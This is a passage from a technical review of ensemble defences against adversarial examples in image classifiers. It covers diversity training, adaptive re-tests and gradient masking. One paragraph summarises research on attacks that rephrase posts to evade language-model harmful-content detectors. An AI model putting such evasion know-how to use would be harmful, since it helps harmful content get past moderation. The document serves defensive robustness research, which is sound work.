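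Some ensembles built for ordinary accuracy have larger differences in depth. *Skin lesion detection based on an ensemble of deep convolutional neural network* (2017) combines AlexNet, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, which have between 8 and 50 layers. It uses a weighted majority vote, partly to resolve ties.

### Weighted and equal votes

The weights in the skin-lesion ensemble are 0.895 for GoogLeNet, 0.862 for VGG-16, 0.851 for AlexNet and 0.846 for ResNet-50. They are so close that they only matter in a tie, when the class GoogLeNet predicts always wins. This makes GoogLeNet the most useful member for an attacker to fool. If GoogLeNet and any other member predict the same wrong class, that class wins even if the remaining two are right, whereas a wrong class predicted by two of the others loses if GoogLeNet and the fourth member are right.

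Strauss and colleagues, Chen and Vorobeychik, and Ravikumar and colleagues all weighted their ensemble members equally, so their attacks don't directly test accuracy weighting. TREND's published accuracies do show how it would have ranked that ensemble's three networks. The 1-bit network is the least accurate on ordinary images but the most robust under attack, while the full-precision network is the most accurate and by far the least robust. Accuracy weighting would therefore rank the networks in reverse order of their robustness to adversarial examples.

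The damage would be limited in this ensemble. The log-odds weights are 2.64 for the full-precision network, 2.01 for the 2-bit network and 1.28 for the 1-bit network, so the two quantised networks can still outvote the full-precision one, by 3.29 to 2.64, when they agree. If all three predict different classes, the weighted vote would always choose the full-precision network's class, whereas TREND's random choice gives that class a one-in-three chance.

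*On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (2022) compares equal and weighted votes on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but it learns the weights instead of deriving them from ordinary accuracy. It measures certified robust accuracy, the share of pictures that the classifier gets right and for which a proof rules out any successful attack within the budget. In most cases the weighted ensemble had the same certified accuracy as its best single member. According to the paper, the weights can simply select networks by giving zero weight to those that contribute nothing.

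Weights that depend on the input create another risk, because the network that sets them may favour the less robust models. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, studied this risk for text, where an attacker misspells or rephrases a post so that a detector no longer flags it. Their ensemble has five language models, and a further neural network sets the weights from their predictions. They argue that the risk arises if only the five language models undergo adversarial training.

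Experiments by Chai and colleagues give this some support. Adversarially training only the detectors gave worse results than training both the detectors and the weighting network this way. Removing adversarial training from both lowered accuracy from 85.6% to 81.7% under known attacks and from 82.9% to 79.3% under a new attack. Chai and colleagues also tried a rule that gives more weight to confident predictions, and the new attack's success rate rose from 13.2% to 15.3%. Fixed weights also did worse than their method.

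These results are on text, and word edits have no equivalent of a pixel budget. The argument also applies only partly to an accuracy-weighted vote. An altered image can't change weights that the defender fixed in advance, but an attacker who knows the weights can still focus on the most influential members.

### Attacks on a single member

Attacking one member is a realistic test if the defender has built part of the ensemble from a public network and kept the rest secret. An ensemble that fails this test is also vulnerable to stronger attackers, who can always choose to use only one member. Goodfellow and colleagues' ensemble of twelve networks failed, which was enough to show that it was vulnerable.

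*Towards Robust Deep Learning with Ensemble Networks and Noisy Layers* (2020) tested ensembles of 50 networks with similar designs. For each dataset, it used 6,750 targeted adversarial examples, one for each combination of 15 pictures, nine wrong labels and 50 networks. With an added noise layer, the CIFAR-10 ensemble was nearly as accurate on these examples as on unaltered pictures. This good result is hard to interpret because each attack was computed on only one of the 50 networks, and targeted examples made on one network rarely transfer to others, as Liu and colleagues found on ImageNet.

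A small example shows how much such a test can miss. Take three members and two classes, and suppose that the members' loss gradients all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The attacker may move the picture a Euclidean distance of 1, and each member fails once its loss has risen by 0.6. By the first-order formula for transfer, the losses rise as follows:

| Attack computed on | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Majority vote |
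|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | right |
| Members 1 and 2 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | wrong |
| All three | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | right |

If every picture behaved like this, an attack on two members would always fool the vote, while an attack on one member or one that follows the average gradient of all three never would. An attacker who has the defender's weights needs to fool only a bare majority, and trying to fool the other members too can make the attack fail. With twelve members there are 792 different majorities of seven, so trying every majority soon takes a lot of computation as ensembles grow.

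The same example shows how voting could make an attack harder. If the members' gradients are at right angles, fooling n members takes a perturbation √n times as long as fooling one. In an ensemble of 50, where a majority is 26, the perturbation would need to be about five times as long. Networks that differ only in their starting weights have gradients far from right angles, since PGD examples usually transfer between them.

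## Ensembles trained so that their members fail on different inputs

Networks trained separately tend to fail on the same adversarial examples, so several groups have changed the training. Diversity training trains an ensemble's members together, with a loss term that rewards them for failing differently. The ensembles below classify CIFAR-10 images and mostly consist of ResNet-20s, all of the same depth. They average their members' probabilities unless another rule is mentioned.

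### Spreading the wrong answers

A network that correctly labels a picture of a cat still gives some probability to the wrong classes. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, train the members to favour different wrong classes, so that an attack pushing one member towards "dog" is less likely to work on the others. Their method, adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), minimises

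Σₖ −ln pₖ(y) − α · H(p̄) − β · ln det(MᵀM)

The first term is the members' ordinary loss. H(p̄) is the entropy of their average prediction, which rises as the probabilities become more even. The matrix M has one column per member, holding that member's probabilities for the wrong classes, rescaled to length 1. The determinant is 1 if the columns are at right angles to each other and 0 if two of them are identical.

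With two members, the determinant is 1 minus the squared cosine between the columns. If both members give dog 8% and fox 2%, the determinant is 0. If the second member gives dog 2% and fox 8%, it rises to 0.78. If one member gives all of its 10% to dog and the other gives all of its 10% to fox, it is 1.

The entropy term is necessary because without it, as Pang and colleagues prove, the loss is lowest when every member gives the right class a probability of 100%. With the term included and their settings for three members and ten classes (α = 2, β = 0.5), their formula gives an ideal probability of only about 59% for the right class. Each member then gives about 14% to each of three wrong classes, and no two members share a wrong class.

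In a white-box test using PGD with ε = 0.01 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale (about 2.5 levels on the 0-to-255 scale), an ensemble of three ADP networks was 48.4% accurate, compared with 23.4% for an ensemble of three ordinary networks. At ε = 0.02, the figures were 30.4% and 6.6%. On unaltered images, the ADP ensemble was 93.4% accurate, compared with 93.2% for the ordinary ensemble, although each ADP network was less accurate on its own than an ordinary network.

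Most of this gain came from the entropy term. Accuracy at ε = 0.01 was already 43.2% with β = 0, which removes the explicit reward for diversity. Diversity may still have contributed, because Pang and colleagues found that the entropy term also makes the members more diverse.

The attack was also weak because its ten steps added up to exactly the perturbation budget. Strauss and colleagues' test of ten small networks had the same problem.

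### Turning the gradients apart

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, push the members' loss gradients apart, because transfer depends on their alignment. Their gradient alignment loss (GAL) is

GAL = ln Σ exp( cos(gₐ, g_b) )

where the sum runs over all pairs of members and gₐ is the gradient of member a's loss with respect to the picture. Training minimises the members' average loss plus λ · GAL. The exponential gives the most similar pairs the most weight. For three members, GAL is 2.10 if all the gradients point the same way, 1.10 if they are at right angles, and 0.60 if they are 120° apart, which is as far apart as three directions can be.

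If two equally sensitive members have gradients at right angles, fooling both takes a perturbation only 41% longer than fooling one, while at 120° it takes one twice as long. Even that advantage depends on the gradients having similar lengths, and *Defending Adversarial Examples by Negative Correlation Ensemble* (2022) points out that GAL does not ensure this. If two gradients are at right angles but one is four times as long as the other, fooling both members takes a perturbation only 3% longer than fooling the less sensitive one.

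GAL also requires changing the networks' units. The usual unit outputs zero for any negative input, which leaves many zeros in the networks' gradients and stops training from adjusting the angles between those gradients. Kariyappa and Qureshi replaced it with a "leaky" unit that keeps a small slope for negative inputs.

They designed GAL against transferred attacks. Their attacker knows the architecture and training data but not the weights, and computes the attack on a separate ensemble of five networks. With ε = 0.03 (about 8 levels), they compared GAL with ensemble adversarial training, which Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues introduced in 2017. Despite its name, that method produces a single network, trained on adversarial examples transferred from other, fixed networks. Kariyappa and Qureshi applied it to the ensemble they were defending. The table gives accuracy under an iterative attack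 with momentum:

| Training of the five ResNet-20s | No attack | Transferred attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.9% | 10.2% |
| GAL | 84.0% | 50.0% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 87.9% | 66.5% |
| Both | 84.7% | 74.1% |

Ensemble adversarial training protected better than GAL and reduced accuracy on unaltered images less. Adding GAL to it raised accuracy under attack by almost 8 points but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 3 points. When the attacker was allowed perturbations three times as large, GAL alone was only 11.7% accurate.

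### Learning from one another's adversarial examples

DVERGE uses adversarial examples during training, but gives each member examples computed on the others. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, a different team from the one that tested large pools of source networks, start with trained members and then repeat these steps:

1. Draw two training pictures, for example a ship and a cat, and choose a layer of the networks.
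2. Alter the ship slightly, so that this layer of member A responds as it does to the cat. The picture still looks like a ship, but member A is now likely to call it a cat.
3. Train the other members to label the altered picture "ship".
4. Do the same with the other members' altered pictures.

In DVERGE, a member never trains on its own altered pictures, so it can keep relying on the brittle patterns that fool it, while the other members learn not to rely on the same ones. This allows higher accuracy on unaltered pictures than adversarial training, but saves little computation. Training three ResNet-20s took 10.5 hours with DVERGE, 11.5 with adversarial training, 7.5 with GAL and 2 with ADP.

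Yang and colleagues measured transfer between ensemble members by running PGD with ε = 0.03 on images that every member classified correctly. In their three-member DVERGE ensemble, 3% to 6% of adversarial examples transferred from one member to another, compared with 60% to 70% for ADP. One pair of GAL members had transfer rates above 80%, although GAL training is meant to reduce such transfer.

They then tested whole ensembles. For transferred attacks, they made 30 altered versions of each picture and counted it as correct only if the ensemble got all 30 right. The white-box attack was PGD with 50 steps and five random starts. These are their results for three members, in per cent:

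| Training | No attack | Transfer from ordinary ensembles, ε = 0.03 | Transfer from ensembles with the same defence, ε = 0.03 | White-box, ε = 0.01 | White-box, ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9 | 0 | – | 1.1 | 0 |
| ADP | 92.8 | 0 | 1.4 | 9.3 | 0 |
| GAL | 88.3 | 39.8 | 13.8 | 9.3 | 0 |
| DVERGE | 91.3 | 51.0 | 23.8 | 37.4 | 2.2 |
| Adversarial training | 77.2 | 73.2 | – | 69.1 | 48.2 |

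GAL and DVERGE lose more than half of their accuracy under transfer when the attacker trains the source networks with the same defence. That attacker needs to know the training method but not the weights. A test that uses only source networks trained without the defence therefore overstates how well these ensembles resist transfer.

The last column shows that an ensemble can still be vulnerable when adversarial examples rarely transfer between its members. At most 6% of the examples made on one DVERGE member fool another, but an attack on all three at once reduces the ensemble's accuracy to 2.2%. With this budget, an attacker can usually find a single change to the input that makes the combined prediction wrong. Adding members helped DVERGE. With eight members, its white-box accuracy was 56.5% at ε = 0.01 and 10.7% at ε = 0.03.

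The result also depended on how much DVERGE could alter the training images. With three members, raising the limit on these changes from 0.03 to 0.07 increased accuracy under transferred attack from 4.2% to 53.2%. With five members, the larger limit left one pair very similar, and 79% of adversarial examples from one fooled the other. Yang and colleagues therefore used 0.05 for larger ensembles.

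ADP's white-box accuracy of 9.3% is far below the 48.4% that Pang and colleagues reported for the same ε. The stronger attack is a more likely cause than the two groups having trained their networks separately. Yang and colleagues also found a sign of gradient masking. At ε = 0.02, the eight-member ADP ensemble kept 4.9% accuracy under white-box attack but only 0.4% under transferred attack. An attacker who has the weights can also use the transferred examples, so the white-box attack must have missed perturbations that work.

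### Smoothness as well as angles

Two networks can have gradients at right angles for a given picture and still fail on the same altered version of it, because the gradients may turn as the picture changes. *TRS* (2021) addresses this by making the networks smoother as well as reducing the similarity of their gradients. It calls a network β-smooth if

‖∇ℓ(x₁) − ∇ℓ(x₂)‖ ≤ β · ‖x₁ − x₂‖

for any two pictures, where ℓ is the loss. A smaller β means that the gradient changes more slowly. Suppose that two gradients have length 1 and start at right angles. Within a distance ε, each can change by at most βε, so the two cannot come to point the same way unless βε is at least 0.71. If β is very large, their angle at the original picture says little about the rest of the attacker's budget.

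The paper proves a lower bound on the probability that a targeted example transfers, which has the form

P(transfer) ≥ C − k · √(1 − S)

Here S is the lowest cosine between the two networks' gradients over all pictures and labels. C and k depend on the budget, the networks' error rates and smoothness, and how well the attack works on the source. The bound guarantees more transfer as S rises.

A low value of this lower bound does not mean that transfer is low, so the paper also proves an upper bound showing that smooth networks with orthogonal gradients have low transfer. The lower bound can also be very loose in practice, because S comes from the single worst picture. One picture on which the gradients point in opposite directions therefore weakens the bound for all the others.

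TRS training adds one penalty for similar gradients and another for lack of smoothness. The TRS paper reports that TRS ensembles were much more robust than ADP, GAL and DVERGE ensembles in tests that included eight white-box attacks.

### What the re-tests left

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested ADP with attacks chosen for it. Yang and colleagues cite that work as evidence that ensembles trained for this kind of diversity are still highly vulnerable.

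Bui and colleagues object to how the re-test used the B&B attack, which starts from a misclassified picture and searches along the decision boundary for a smaller change. The starting picture came from PGD with ε = 0.15, whereas the ADP networks had trained on adversarial examples with budgets of 0.01 to 0.05. Bui and colleagues argue that PGD alone had reduced accuracy to 0.1%, so B&B contributed very little.

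Starting B&B from a large change is fair if the final change has to fit the intended budget, because the attack is designed to shrink the starting change. Yang and colleagues' result with ordinary PGD also counts against ADP, so the case against ADP doesn't depend on B&B.

Yu, Gao and Xu (2022) re-tested all four methods with MORA, an attack designed for ensembles. MORA recalculates the members' weights at every step to avoid wasting effort on members that are already wrong or so confident that they hardly respond. A member's weight is the rate at which the ensemble's margin (the right class's lead over the highest-scoring wrong class) changes with that member's own margin. Once a member is wrong, its weight becomes zero.

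Suppose there are two classes, and three members assign probabilities of 0.99, 0.60 and 0.20 to the right class. If the ensemble averages probabilities, MORA weights the members in the ratio 1 : 24 : 0, so nearly all the weight is on the second. If the members' scores are equally sensitive to the pixels, an ordinary attack on the average would put about 39% of the weight on the third member, which is already wrong. Yu and colleagues combine MORA's weighted objective with the ensemble's ordinary loss in varying proportions, because further lowering the right-class probability of a member that is already wrong can still help fool an ensemble that averages.

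They also rescale the raw scores so that confident networks don't produce vanishing gradients, and they replace each vote with a softened version that has a usable gradient. Their strongest test adds a targeted attack for each of the nine wrong labels.

The table gives white-box accuracy in per cent with ε = 0.01. The earlier results all use averaged probabilities. Those for ADP with three and five members come from Pang and colleagues, and the others from Yang and colleagues.

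| Defence | Members | Earlier result | MORA: averaged probabilities | MORA: majority vote | MORA: averaged logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 3 | 48.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| ADP | 5 | 44.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| ADP | 8 | 12.7 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| GAL | 3 | 9.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| GAL | 5 | 32.2 | 16.1 | 12.3 | 19.4 |
| GAL | 8 | 38.8 | 27.4 | 20.2 | 30.7 |
| DVERGE | 3 | 37.4 | 25.3 | 22.9 | 36.8 |
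| DVERGE | 5 | 47.7 | 39.5 | 34.5 | 49.6 |
| DVERGE | 8 | 56.5 | 55.6 | 46.1 | 60.5 |
| TRS | 3 | – | 7.6 | 5.4 | 12.1 |
| TRS | 5 | – | 12.5 | 8.4 | 15.8 |
| TRS | 8 | – | 15.6 | 10.7 | 18.2 |

ADP loses almost all of its robustness. DVERGE keeps much more of its robustness, and with eight members its accuracy is within a percentage point of the original result. Yu and colleagues attribute this to DVERGE's resemblance to adversarial training.

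The TRS rows deserve less weight because they may not show the method at its best. Yu and colleagues could not obtain trained TRS networks, so they trained their own with the official code. These networks had only 69% to 73% accuracy on unaltered images, compared with about 92% for DVERGE.

Yu and colleagues list their own "nominal" accuracies beside the re-tested ones, but the nominal accuracies don't always match the published figures. For three ADP members they give 29.1%, whereas Pang and colleagues reported 48.4%, so they underestimate how far ADP's robustness had been overstated.

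Majority voting was the least robust rule in nine of the twelve ensembles, and the three exceptions all had accuracies below 2%. For DVERGE, averaging logits kept accuracy 14 to 15 points higher than voting did. Voting's weakness is surprising because an attacker has to fool at least half of the members to defeat a vote, whereas MORA could defeat eight-member ensembles by fooling three members when the ensembles averaged probabilities and two when they averaged logits. Voting probably does worse because pushing an input just past a member's decision boundary removes that member's whole vote for the right class, but only slightly reduces its support for that class in an average.

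Weaker attacks can hide this disadvantage. Five ADP networks that voted kept 10.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, and 0.6% under MORA. When the same networks averaged their logits instead, accuracy was nearly the same under both attacks.

Averaging logits doesn't remove every obstacle to the attack. For eight GAL members with averaged logits, accuracy was 53.7% under PGD and 30.7% under MORA. For eight DVERGE members, the results of the two attacks differed by at most half a point. Averaging probabilities therefore can't be the only cause of the misleading GAL results. The gradients that GAL pushes apart probably cancel when the attack averages them, without making the ensemble robust.

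None of the twelve ensembles does well at the usual budget of about 8 levels (ε = 0.03). The ensemble of eight DVERGE members kept at most 4.4% accuracy, and every other ensemble kept less than 1%. At ε = 0.02, the eight DVERGE members kept 16.9% with averaged probabilities, 11.5% with voting and 23.3% with averaged logits.

### Why low transfer between members is not enough

Bui and colleagues argue that an ensemble cannot be secure against white-box attack unless its members withstand direct attack, even if adversarial examples don't transfer between them. They used PGD with a budget of 8 levels to compare two-member ensembles whose training included adversarial examples.

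One method trains each of an ensemble's two members on its own adversarial examples and also shows it those computed on the other member. If the member already tends to label one of the other's examples correctly, training reinforces the right answer. Otherwise, training pushes it towards equal probabilities for all classes, so that a confident mistake doesn't outweigh the other member's prediction.

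The table compares this method with ADP. The last four rows divide the pictures by what happened under an attack on the whole ensemble.

| | ADP | Bui and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of a member under direct attack | 32.1% | 41.6% |
| Average accuracy of a member on examples made on the other | 61.7% | 58.4% |
| Both members right | 25.7% | 39.9% |
| Only one member right | 24.8% | 10.7% |
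| Both members wrong | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| Ensemble right | 42.9% | 45.5% |

Adversarial examples transferred slightly less between the ADP members, yet the ADP ensemble was less robust than the other ensemble. The share of pictures on which both members failed was the same in the two ensembles, but the share on which both were right was lower for ADP. When both members are right, their average is always correct. When only one was right, the ADP ensemble gave the wrong answer about three times in ten.

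These results support the claim that low transfer isn't sufficient, but the stronger claim about individual robustness doesn't have to hold. In the earlier example of three voting members with gradients at right angles, fooling two takes a perturbation 1.41 times as long as fooling one. With a budget between those two lengths, an attacker could fool any one member but not the majority. Diversity among weak members can therefore help within a narrow range of budgets, which may be why DVERGE keeps much of its accuracy at ε = 0.01 and almost none at ε = 0.03.

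### Diversity among adversarially trained members

Diversity could still be worthwhile as an addition to adversarial training. *LOTOS* (2024), which introduces a method that makes members differ layer by layer, notes that newer work often combines the two. Yang and colleagues tested this combination with DVERGE:

| Training | Members | No attack | Transferred attack, ε = 0.03 | White-box, ε = 0.01 | White-box, ε = 0.03 |
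|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 3 | 77.2% | 73.2% | 69.1% | 48.2% |
| Adversarial and DVERGE | 3 | 81.4% | 75.3% | 71.4% | 44.1% |
| Adversarial | 8 | 79.4% | 74.9% | 70.9% | 48.9% |
| Adversarial and DVERGE | 8 | 85.0% | 76.8% | 72.3% | 40.8% |

Adding DVERGE improves ordinary accuracy by 4 to 6 points and helps a little against transferred and small white-box attacks. Under the larger white-box attack, it lowers accuracy by 4 points with three members and by 8 with eight. Yang and colleagues think that learning varied brittle features takes up capacity that the networks could otherwise use for robust ones.

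The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because adversarial training alone used examples computed on the whole ensemble, while the combined method used examples computed on each member.

Yu and colleagues re-tested the combined ensembles at ε = 0.03. With averaged probabilities, accuracy under the MORA attack was 42.7% for three members, 40.8% for five and 39.4% for eight. With majority voting, it was 38.2%, 36.0% and 34.0%. Voting was the worst rule under MORA, but it would have looked like the best if the ensembles had been tested only with PGD, a weaker attack that left the three-member vote at 55.4%.

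The DVERGE loss is a more likely cause of reduced robustness than ensemble size, although Yu and colleagues conclude that larger ensembles can harm robustness. The loss adds one term for each of the other members, so the total weight of these terms grows with the ensemble while the weight of adversarial training stays the same. Yang and colleagues point this out in their own work on DVERGE, and their ensembles with adversarial training alone didn't become less robust as they grew.

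For ADP, the benefit also depends on the attack. In Pang and colleagues' test at ε = 0.02, adding ADP to adversarial training raised accuracy under PGD from 32.8% to 36.2%. Bui and colleagues ran stronger attacks on ResNets with a budget of 8 levels, and obtained these accuracies in per cent:

| Adversarially trained networks | PGD, 250 steps | B&B | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 41.4 | 37.0 | 16.1 |
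| Three networks | 43.8 | 39.3 | 18.4 |
| Three networks with ADP | 45.1 | 38.3 | 17.6 |
| Three networks with Bui and colleagues' method | 48.6 | 44.2 | 20.8 |

ADP scores 1.3 points higher than ordinary adversarial training under PGD but about a point lower under the other two attacks. Those two attacks were run on only 1,000 images, so a one-point difference means little. With smaller convolutional networks, though, a three-member ensemble scored 28.1% under AutoAttack with ADP and 25.5% without it.

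Bui and colleagues' method does best in every column, but its lead over an ordinary ensemble of three networks shrinks from 4.8 points under PGD to 2.4 under AutoAttack. This lead may not come from diversity, since adversarial examples transferred more easily between its members than between ADP's. The method also trains each member on more varied adversarial examples.

Going from one network to three adds only about 2 points in each column and triples the number of weights. Mądry and colleagues found that adding capacity makes a single adversarially trained network more robust, so the extra weights, rather than the averaging, could account for the gain.

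A fair comparison would test the ensemble against a single network of the same total size. A ResNet-56 has three times as many residual blocks as a ResNet-20 of the same width, so it has about as many weights as an ensemble of three ResNet-20s. Adversarially training the ensemble and the single network, then attacking them in the same way, would show whether a defender gains more from a deeper network or from extra members.

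## Ensemble defences re-tested with attacks designed for them

MORA lowered the measured robustness of several diversity-trained ensembles because Yu and colleagues had designed it for ensembles. Other researchers have re-tested other ensemble defences with adaptive attacks, which they designed with full knowledge of each defence.

### What an adaptive attack can settle

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) requires the evaluator to build an adaptive attack after the designers have fully specified the defence. The evaluator may use the weights, the code and the rule that combines the members. Only the threat model, here mainly the perturbation budget, restricts the attack. If the designers then change the defence, the evaluator must adapt the attack to match.

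When an attack finds a picture within the budget that the defence gets wrong, anyone can confirm the error by running the defence on that picture. But an attack can fail to find such a picture even when one exists, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true value. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, point out that a high score under AutoAttack can't by itself show whether the defence is strong or the attack is weak.

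Combining several attacks picture by picture gives a tighter upper limit on a defence's accuracy under attack. Suppose one attack succeeds on pictures 1 to 60 out of 100, and another succeeds on pictures 41 to 100. Each attack alone leaves 40% accuracy, but an attacker who tries both succeeds on every picture, which leaves 0%. *Obfuscated Gradients* recommends reporting the combined result.

### Signs of gradient masking

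*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) describes gradient masking as occurring when a network's gradients are not useful for finding adversarial examples. It treats masking as a matter of degree, so a defence can be partly robust and still look much stronger than it is.

One sign of a failing attack is accuracy that stays above zero under an unlimited budget. With ε = 1 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale, an attacker can replace any picture with any other, so a working attack should always succeed. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) used this check on ResNet-20 classifiers. In one case, an iterative attack with momentum left 16% accuracy at ε = 1, which showed that the attack was failing.

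Masking is also likely if one-step FGSM finds adversarial examples that a multi-step attack misses, or if a gradient-free attack does better than a gradient-based one. A defence can pass all these checks and still mask its gradients. Masking doesn't require an obvious obstacle such as rounding either. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports strong masking in fully differentiable models.

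### Combined detectors and specialist networks

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, asked whether combining several weak defences produces a strong one (this is not the He who introduced ResNets). They tested three combinations on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with an attack that searches for the smallest successful change. For each dataset, they drew 100 test pictures and kept those the classifier labelled correctly.

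Feature squeezing, by Xu, Evans and Qi, runs one classifier on the original picture, a copy with fewer colour levels and a smoothed copy. It flags the picture as adversarial if the classifier's probabilities for any two of these differ too much. Its designers reported 99.74% detection accuracy, but only against attackers who didn't know about the detector. Warren He and colleagues attacked the detector by following the gradients for the original picture and the smoothed copy, ignoring the gradient for the copy with fewer colour levels, and keeping only pictures that passed the complete detector.

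Abbasi and Gagné's specialist ensemble is a voting defence. For MNIST, it has one generalist network and 20 specialists in ten pairs. The specialists in each pair divide the ten digits between them, so ten specialists and the generalist can name any given digit. If all eleven name it, that digit wins. Otherwise all 21 networks vote, and a small share of votes for the winner suggests an attack. To attack this defence, Warren He and colleagues chose a wrong digit at random and added up the losses of the eleven networks that could name it.

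The last combination consisted of three separately published detectors for CIFAR-10 and rejected a picture if any of them did. He et al. added "rejected" to the classifier as an extra class, then searched for changes to the picture that led to a wrong label other than "rejected".

All three attacks succeeded on every picture, although the combinations did raise the average size of the change, measured as a Euclidean distance on the 0-to-1 scale:

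| Defence | Dataset | Change needed without the defence | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 1.38 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| Specialists | MNIST | 1.38 | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

He and colleagues call these changes small. That is fair for CIFAR-10, where a distance of 0.60 is a root-mean-square change of about 3 levels out of 255. But on MNIST, a distance of 4.76 is a change of about 43 levels, so feature squeezing made the attack considerably harder. Most of that difficulty came from reducing the colours to black and white, which by itself required a distance of 3.86.

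On CIFAR-10, fooling the complete squeezing detector took a smaller change (0.60) than fooling colour reduction alone (0.95). Adding checks is unlikely to make a defence easier to fool, so the attack on colour reduction alone probably missed smaller changes that would have worked. The distances in the table are likewise upper limits on the change an attacker needs.

Fooling the ensemble of specialists took a change 81% larger than fooling a single network. If the eleven networks' gradients had been equally long and at right angles to one another, it would have taken a change about 3.3 times as large, so the specialists' weaknesses must have overlapped a good deal. The real benefit may be smaller than 81%, because the attack on the ensemble aimed to make all the networks agree on one particular digit, while the attack on the single network was apparently untargeted.

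He and colleagues also measured transfer between the three detectors. Adversarial examples designed against Metzen and colleagues' detector also evaded Gong and colleagues' detector 51% of the time and Feinman and colleagues' 92% of the time, so between 43% and 51% of them must have evaded all three. Examples designed against Feinman and colleagues' detector evaded the other two much less often, 21% and 18% of the time. This low transfer didn't protect the combination, because the attacker could target all three detectors at once.

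### EMPIR

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, re-tested thirteen published defences and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one. Three were ensembles: ADP, EMPIR and one based on error-correcting codes.

In *EMPIR*, Sen, Raghunathan and Ravindran (2020) combine one full-precision network with two that store their weights and layer outputs in 2 or 4 bits, and the three decide by majority vote. They expected the low-precision networks to resist attacks and the full-precision one to maintain accuracy on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10 without an attack, the ensemble was 72.6% accurate, compared with 74.5% for a single full-precision network.

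In the original evaluation, the three-network ensemble had 13.5% accuracy under PGD with ε = 0.1 (about 26 pixel levels out of 255) and 40 steps. Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to 1.5% with a smaller ε of 0.031 (about 8 levels) by running PGD for 100 steps on the average of the networks' probabilities. They knew that this objective didn't match the majority vote, which an attack can change by fooling only two networks, but they tried it first because it was simple.

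Sen and colleagues had averaged the gradient only over the members that voted for the winning class, so the networks under attack could change from one step to the next. This may have weakened the attack. The re-test changed both the objective and the number of steps, so it doesn't show how much each change contributed.

EMPIR's original results already contained warning signs. The undefended network kept 10.7% accuracy under the same PGD attack, while Yang and colleagues' ordinary ensembles kept none at ε = 0.03, so the attack was probably weak even against an undefended network. EMPIR's advantage under PGD was also less than 3 percentage points.

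Sen and colleagues' headline gain of 15.2 points is an average over four attacks. More than half of it comes from the Carlini–Wagner attack, which left EMPIR with 48.5% accuracy. They list a limit of 50 steps for that attack but no perturbation budget. An attack without a budget should eventually fool the model on every picture, so the 48.5% reflects the attack's limitations more than EMPIR's robustness. Averaging over attacks also credits a defence for resisting attacks that a sensible attacker wouldn't choose.

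### Error-correcting codes

Verma and Swami's 2019 ensemble gives each class a codeword, a string of zeros and ones. Each network learns to predict one digit of the string, and the ensemble chooses the class whose codeword is closest to the networks' combined output. If there are two classes, with codewords 000 and 111, and each network outputs only 0 or 1, this is a majority vote among three networks.

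More classes need longer codewords:

| Class | Codeword |
|---|---|
| Cat | 00000 |
| Dog | 11100 |
| Fox | 00111 |
| Ship | 11011 |

Any two of these codes differ in at least three digits, so the ensemble can correct one wrong digit. If an attacker makes the first network err on a cat, the output is 10000, which is still closest to "cat". If the second network errs too, the output is 11000, which is closest to "dog". Because the networks learn different groupings of the classes, the designers hoped that an attack on one wouldn't fool the others.

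Verma and Swami reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 and nearly 40% at ε = 0.5. They took the decline as evidence against gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion, because accuracy should have reached zero at such a large budget.

The 40% robust accuracy was impossible at ε = 0.5, because an attacker with that budget can turn every picture into the same uniform grey. A classifier without randomness must give that grey picture a single label, which is right for only a tenth of CIFAR-10, so its true robust accuracy can't exceed 10%.

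The cause was the code that combined the networks. It passed each score through a sigmoid, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and then took logarithms twice. In 32-bit arithmetic, the sigmoid of 20 rounds to exactly 1, so the gradient vanishes. Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoid and one of the logarithms, and used a loss based on the gap between raw scores. Accuracy at ε = 0.031 fell below 20%. It fell below 5% when they targeted each of the nine wrong classes from five random starting points and kept any successful adversarial example found along the way.

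### Layers of one network as an ensemble

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) built an ensemble from the layers of a single ResNet-152. They attached a small linear classifier to each layer, so the network makes predictions at many depths. The network's input is a stack of four copies of the picture, at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, with random noise, shifts and colour changes.

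Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested how attacks transfer between layers at different depths by attacking one layer's classifier at a time on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8 levels and without the stacked copies. The attacked classifier's accuracy fell to zero, but the attack mostly affected classifiers near that layer. Attacks on early layers didn't fool the middle or late ones, and attacks on late layers left the early and middle ones largely unaffected.

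This is surprising because a classifier on an early layer is in effect a shallow network that shares all its layers with the deeper ones. Adversarial examples made on ResNet-18 often fool ResNet-101, even though the two networks are trained separately and have no layers in common. A linear classifier may be easy to fool because it uses only a few patterns in a layer's output, while later layers can still use the rest. Classifiers on early layers are also less accurate, and those layers never had to classify pictures on their own, so the result may not carry over to ordinary shallow networks.

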